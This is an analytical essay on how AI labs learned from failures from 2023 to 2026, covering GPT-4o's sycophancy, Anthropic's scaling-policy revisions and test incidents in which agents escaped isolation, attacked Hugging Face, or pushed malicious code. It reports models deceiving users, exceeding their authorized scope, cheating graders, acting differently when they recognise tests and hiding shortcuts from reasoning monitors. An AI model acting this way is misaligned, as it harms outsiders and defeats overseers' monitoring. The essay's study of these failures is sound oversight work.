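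Arguably, the evaluation loop worked here. No set of tests can anticipate every fault, so a company needs to watch its product in use, reverse mistakes quickly and test for them next time. Lambert counts about three and a half days from release to rollback, whereas BP took years to act on much clearer warnings. He thinks OpenAI handled the response very well, and finds it in some ways impressive that such failures aren't more common.

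But OpenAI rolled the update back quickly because the flattery was so absurd, and the version it restored was sycophantic too. That version dated from late March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had begun to receive strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Millions of people therefore kept using a model with a milder form of the same fault until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August.

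The loop was slow to detect this milder fault because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It's unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But they show why quickly rolling back an update that gives ridiculous compliments, which users can easily spot, is weak evidence that the product is safe, since someone who is losing touch with reality may give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

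### What OpenAI promised to change

Most of the changes OpenAI promised were single-loop. It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its offline evaluations and user trials, and publish more about each update. It also planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch. These changes help catch a bad model but don't settle what OpenAI would do if the results conflicted again. Testing for sycophancy also doesn't help catch other faults that nobody has thought to test for.

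In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also a better measure of the same goal, but someone may be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything.

OpenAI went further by promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, based on rough measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." This promise rejected the assumption behind the April launch and was specific enough to check, but it did not give the testers a veto. The people who approved the update could weigh the same doubts against the same numbers and approve it again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main lesson at the time was that it urgently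 needed tests for sycophancy.

### New tests and early users

OpenAI soon had a test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the new model in August, reports that developers scored how sycophantic responses were in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of such conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. That result proves little on its own, since developers had trained the model to improve on a similar score. But in early trials with real users, sycophancy was also 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

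Outside evidence also suggests that the new model was safer. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI updated the model again in October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

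OpenAI has also had outsiders test models before launch. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. That resembles the promised alpha phase, but partners testing a model for real work are unlikely to include many people who depend on it for companionship.

### User approval after the rollback

It is less clear that OpenAI stopped treating users' approval as evidence of a good model. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August, says the company had changed how it used feedback and cared more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent. OpenAI would still track whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly because it believed this showed ChatGPT was useful, but the April trial had shown that people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

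Three days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described widespread anger among users on Reddit. OpenAI gave in and restored access within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI had just acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Still, letting people choose an old model is less risky than giving it to everyone by default, and some users needed time to move their work to the new one.

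Pressure from rivals then made user numbers more important. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman later called for "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Such signals can improve a product without encouraging flattery, but the call shows that OpenAI still wanted to use them.

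OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Decoder reports that over 20,000 people signed petitions in protest, and that Altman had earlier acknowledged that the model was harming some users. The company's official reasons did not mention harm. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from its admirers had directly shaped the personality of later models. OpenAI did resist vocal users, but it had little to lose by then because so few people still used the model.

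### Launches that OpenAI stopped

The hardest promise for OpenAI to keep was to stop a launch on judgment alone. It may have done so with "adult mode", a feature for erotic conversations that Altman announced in October 2025. NDTV reports that OpenAI's well-being advisers warned in January 2026 that users might become emotionally attached to the chatbot. In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to research the effects first.

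The advisers' judgment probably mattered, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its system for estimating users' ages had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of tests. Investors had also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had shut down its video app Sora that same week, so the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from side projects.

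A clearer change came in September 2026, when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less prone to giving up on tasks too easily, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission.

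In spring 2025, a bad result on a test for deception would probably not have blocked a launch. Such a result had now helped to stop one, as OpenAI had promised. Giving up the planned release made the promise more credible, but the sacrifice was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. The public was also increasingly worried about AI agents that overstepped their instructions, so releasing this one could have hurt the company's reputation.

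The cancellation differed from the April 2025 decision because this time the evaluation results favored stopping. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorized scope and reporting its actions. OpenAI has not publicly described a case in which it canceled a launch because testers were uneasy even though the metrics looked good, though it may have done so privately. In one known case, human judgment helped excuse a bad score. GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of prohibited content. Researchers who read its responses in one of those categories judged the violations to be low in severity, and OpenAI released the model while promising improvements.

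OpenAI examined the assumption that good scores and happy users mean a model is ready. It rejected that assumption in writing, and its later conduct is partly consistent with the rejection. A model's bad behavior can now block its launch, which is a modest case of double-loop learning under the broader 1978 definition. It remains unproven whether a tester's unease can also block a launch when every score is good.

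## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It dropped a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and said some assumptions behind the old policy had turned out to be wrong. OpenAI changed its stated view of test scores after a launch went wrong, but Anthropic cited no such failure. Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word under competitive pressure.

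### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, when its models did little more than chat. It wanted rules for dangers that didn't exist yet but could arrive quickly, so it made if-then commitments to adopt stricter safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and guarded more capable models against misuse and theft. The company defined both in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

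PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company can't keep up with its own safety procedures. For example, if a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and Anthropic's filters still let through one such request in ten, the company would have to withhold the model and stop training stronger ones until the filters improved, even if a rival was about to launch.

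The promise had limits from the start. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's 2023 announcement, called the commitments its "current best guess". The board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. GovAI points out that the policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A broader clause in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

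People disagreed about how binding the policy was. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. But a commenter on LessWrong's copy of the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, did not expect a pause and thought the policy did not strictly require one.

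### What Anthropic hoped the policy would do

Anthropic had a four-part "theory of change" for how the policy would make AI safer. Inside the company, it wanted the policy to act as a forcing function, making launches depend on safeguards so that staff would build them faster. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other companies would copy the policy and governments might later turn it into law. It meant the thresholds to create agreement about risk, because a model that crossed one would give Anthropic evidence to show rivals and governments. Finally, Anthropic knew it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, such as stopping misuse by hostile states. It hoped the danger would be obvious by then and governments would help.

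In 2026 Anthropic judged that the first two parts had largely worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it had built programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and it put the full standard into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and California, New York and the European Union began to require such documents.

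The other two parts mostly failed. They depended on tests clearly showing when a model became dangerous, and on governments responding to those results.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Most of the early revisions changed tests and thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the maximum gap between rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter deadline left too little time to improve the tests. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had finished one round three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research and turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint, which prompts more tests but doesn't automatically trigger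 stricter safeguards. These revisions were single-loop learning, since the promise to pause and the goal of keeping risk acceptable stayed the same.

The original policy had specified tests in advance, which assumed that Anthropic could choose the right ones before it had seen the model. Anthropic gave up that assumption in Version 2.0. It said that such tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, so it would instead have to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin that its tests couldn't reliably measure. Anthropic was now more honest about the limits of its tests, but the new policy left more to the company's judgment.

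In March 2025, version 2.1 added and split some thresholds. Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, the same month that Anthropic had to start meeting the ASL-3 security standard, version 2.2 narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards.

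### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that a model posed little risk. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, since someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still fail to grow it. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because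 it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act.

The company also wrote that government action had been slow and that politicians now cared more about competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organization RAND describes its top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

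Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but security against theft by state hackers became a recommendation for the industry. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, and now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

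Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The threshold applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and reaching it would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling out that ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

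To compensate, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

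Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the explanation depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version and publish their comments. GovAI welcomed the reports, especially because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, but objected that without broader outside review, the company would be "grading its own homework".

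### How Anthropic came to declare a threshold met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, the newest, requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said it had to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, but the change also means fewer employees can object to what a public report leaves out.

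The other main changes concerned the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company can also meet the threshold if AI doubles the pace of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in one year. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI.

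In August the company published a Risk Report on its models as of July 15. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

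According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. When a result is this close, small choices about how to measure progress can decide the answer. Readers can't check those choices because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

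Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 2 it told investors that it had previously noticed a large acceleration only after it happened. On November 9 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, and it makes sense to rely partly on forecasts, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to assess them.

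Under version 3.4, meeting this threshold doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic plans more research on security, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and records of all critical development work, which AI will search for signs of trouble. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), reports that Anthropic is considering revising the policy again to ensure that people always stay in control of developing its most advanced models.

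### Correcting a mistake or lowering a goal

Defenders of version 3.0 say Anthropic admitted a mistake openly and before it had to. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like" and that the new commitments have more effect when governments do little. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. A commenter on the post replied with a passage from his earlier work, in which a company promises to delay a model "if needed" and says nothing about waiting for others.

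GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the change at first. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and concluded that honesty about this was better than a commitment it wouldn't follow. They also repeat Anthropic's point that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

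In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz also says he thinks Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promises. He still blames it for breaking them, because people had relied on them when deciding whether to support the company. Habryka similarly calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking its promises. So critics and defenders disagree less about the new policy than about what Anthropic owed people who believed in the old one.

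Judged by the three questions, Anthropic examined specific assumptions and changed them. It no longer expects thresholds to give clear signals or governments to act once models cross them, and it no longer assumes that pausing unilaterally would make the world safer. It is harder to say whether its conduct changed. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, and by April 2026 the odds were close to zero. If Anthropic was never going to pause, version 3.0 brought its espoused theory into line with its theory-in-use. That made the policy more honest about what Anthropic would do, but the only new conduct was the reports and outside reviews.

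This may have been double-loop learning, but it loosened a safety commitment. The new reasoning makes sense. If pausing only lets careless labs set the pace, a careful lab should pause less often. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is also when it has the strongest motive to find flaws in the promise. Encouraging people to question every goal can therefore weaken rules meant to hold under pressure. One remedy is to decide in advance who may change a rule and what evidence they need. Anthropic's policy required board approval for changes but set no standard of evidence for them.

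### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's promises, like Anthropic's, depended on its rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the framework tracks.

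Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some measures in its Frontier Safety Framework were recommendations for the whole industry, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and said more about models that might resist being shut down, but it did not change its reasoning about competitors.

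The similarity suggests that competition influenced all three companies, though each could also have noticed on its own that a pause by one lab achieves little. GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If Anthropic dropped its promise only because a pause would let less careful rivals take the lead, it should still be willing to pause when it is well ahead. Version 3.4 commits it to do so. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. However, Anthropic decides for itself how far ahead it is. Keeping the commitment would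 support the idea that the company corrected a mistake, but repeatedly finding that its lead was not quite clear enough would look more like a retreat.

Records from before 2026 could also show whether staff doubted the promise while pausing was still a distant possibility, or only once models approached the thresholds. Lobbying is another sign, since GovAI argues that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push hard for regulation.

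The November 2026 declaration gives some support to the argument about bad incentives, because Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold after such an announcement had become less burdensome. But it did so in a document for investors, where hiding a known risk can lead to lawsuits.

Later that month, Anthropic delayed a model even though no rule required it to. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work falls short. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety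 and security. The company will try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, although Amodei wants lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic will never slow down alone. But protesters and safety researchers had been criticizing the company for weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay may have cost it little. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay may not persuade him, but a longer one while a competitor released a better model would be much stronger evidence.

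## Safety tests that went wrong in 2026

Anthropic's old promise to pause depended on tests revealing dangerous abilities before anyone got hurt. In July 2026, models attacked real targets during two such tests. Google later described a training run in which a model's written reasoning became a less reliable guide to its behavior. Each organization could fix the test, question its assumptions, or both.

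### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI gave them weaker safeguards than its released products have. It intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible.

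The test itself contributed to the breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader also checked how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. Training may have made matters worse, since agents in an earlier run had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting the systems around them.

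In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests, but its leaders didn't know about the message board. As with Product X, different groups held different parts of the evidence, but here the May observation seems to have stayed with the team that made it, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone softened it.

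OpenAI detected the activity on July 19 and disclosed it two days later. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also delayed its next model, Astra, and began moving risky work into more isolated environments with less internet access.

OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had not run them on these tests. It calculated that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rules, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they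 can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI had assumed that models in a test environment needed fewer safeguards than models in public use. It examined and rejected that assumption, then made considerable sacrifices to change its conduct, which counts as double-loop learning under the broader 1978 definition. Outside pressure may have helped. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for disclosure in July, and the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company in August.

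OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. This widened the search from other break-ins to the many other kinds of harm that misaligned behavior can cause. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

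### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

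UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do, so the model didn't have to break out of anything. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Internet access remained standard even though AISI knew that models broke the rules of its tests. On July 21, a week before it discovered the incident, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

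AISI sells no models, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for the delay. This somewhat supports Argyris's view that a measuring routine can discourage people from questioning it, although AISI may just have had no time to review an old decision while new models kept arriving.

Afterwards, AISI decided to stop granting internet access by default and to make staff justify it for each test. It began building monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and started auditing past evaluations. It also added checks that tasks are solvable, because faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes, because AISI named a specific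 assumption, gave it up and changed how it works.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a partner's misconfigured test environment gave it access. Anthropic had therefore held evidence of the January case for about six months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

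In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of Mythos 5's behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated AISI's incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces added. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

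A lab that tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have got good answers but predicted its behavior poorly. Similarly, Argyris could learn little about how his executives would treat Y from what they said about good management.

Anthropic also criticized its own model severely. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behavior as overreach and dishonesty. Before the incident, Anthropic had warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task, but had rated its behavior as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. AISI then built a test with 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it often reached the limit on how much text it could handle. Even so, Anthropic's earlier tests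 had shown little sign of such a large difference.

### Evaluation awareness

Newer Claude models did much better in AISI's simulated scenarios. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also recognized the test much more often, which is called evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 had mentioned that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) might be under test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

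Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of all tests, testers will see it misbehave 5% of the time. If its successor recognizes 90% of them, testers will see 1% and may report a fivefold improvement, although both models misbehave equally often in use. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Labs use test behavior to predict behavior in use, and evaluation awareness can make that prediction less accurate even as scores improve.

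Anthropic measures evaluation awareness partly by examining activity inside the model, which can reveal awareness the model never puts into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's latest figures. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a safety score. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

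A model that recognizes a simulation may also behave worse than it would in reality. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's delayed model. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's work after the breach had not removed this behavior. But in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fake, so it might have been more careful on the real internet.

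That is limited comfort, because models can be wrong about what is real. In July, Mythos 5 called the real people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. This would change how testers interpret results, which a harder test alone would not do.

Testers can also make their scenarios harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a setting that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Even then, a model may score well because misbehaving is difficult. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but the main reasons in its reasoning trace were practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

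### Google's penalty on written reasoning

OpenAI's new monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing, but Google found that training can make them less likely to do so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in the training run described earlier, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

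If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at first, mentioning 888 and hiding 112, a 61% fall in mentioned shortcuts would leave about 346. If those were 63.6% of the new total, the model would be taking about 544 shortcuts and hiding 198 of them. Total shortcuts would have fallen by 46%, less than the indicator's 61%, while hidden ones rose by 77%.

The true result may be worse, because Google's separate count of signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. By that count, 1,000 shortcuts would become 1,260, about 459 of them hidden. Total cheating fell in one calculation and rose in the other, so the measures probably don't count the same things. But in both, hidden cheating rose while the indicator improved, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

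Google published the result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. The run wasn't for a product, so there was no release to delay. Google examined the assumption that a model which mentions fewer shortcuts is taking fewer. It already had a rule based on doubting this assumption, so the accident confirmed its belief and gave it no reason to change course. The case is therefore neither an example of double-loop learning nor a failure.

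The accident raises doubts about how well labs follow such rules. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of its model Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, one error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. Both labs may need automatic checks that their training code follows their rules.

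Monitoring can also fail when a model writes down its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's false reasoning made the attack seem permitted.

### Less time for outside testers

Outside testers could catch some of these problems before release, but several say the labs give them too little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in the week after the breach became public, reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model, with limited use, and larger tests cost more to run. The article gives only the testers' side, not the labs' reasons for the shorter periods. Competition is a likely reason, since Axios describes the companies as racing to get new models to market.

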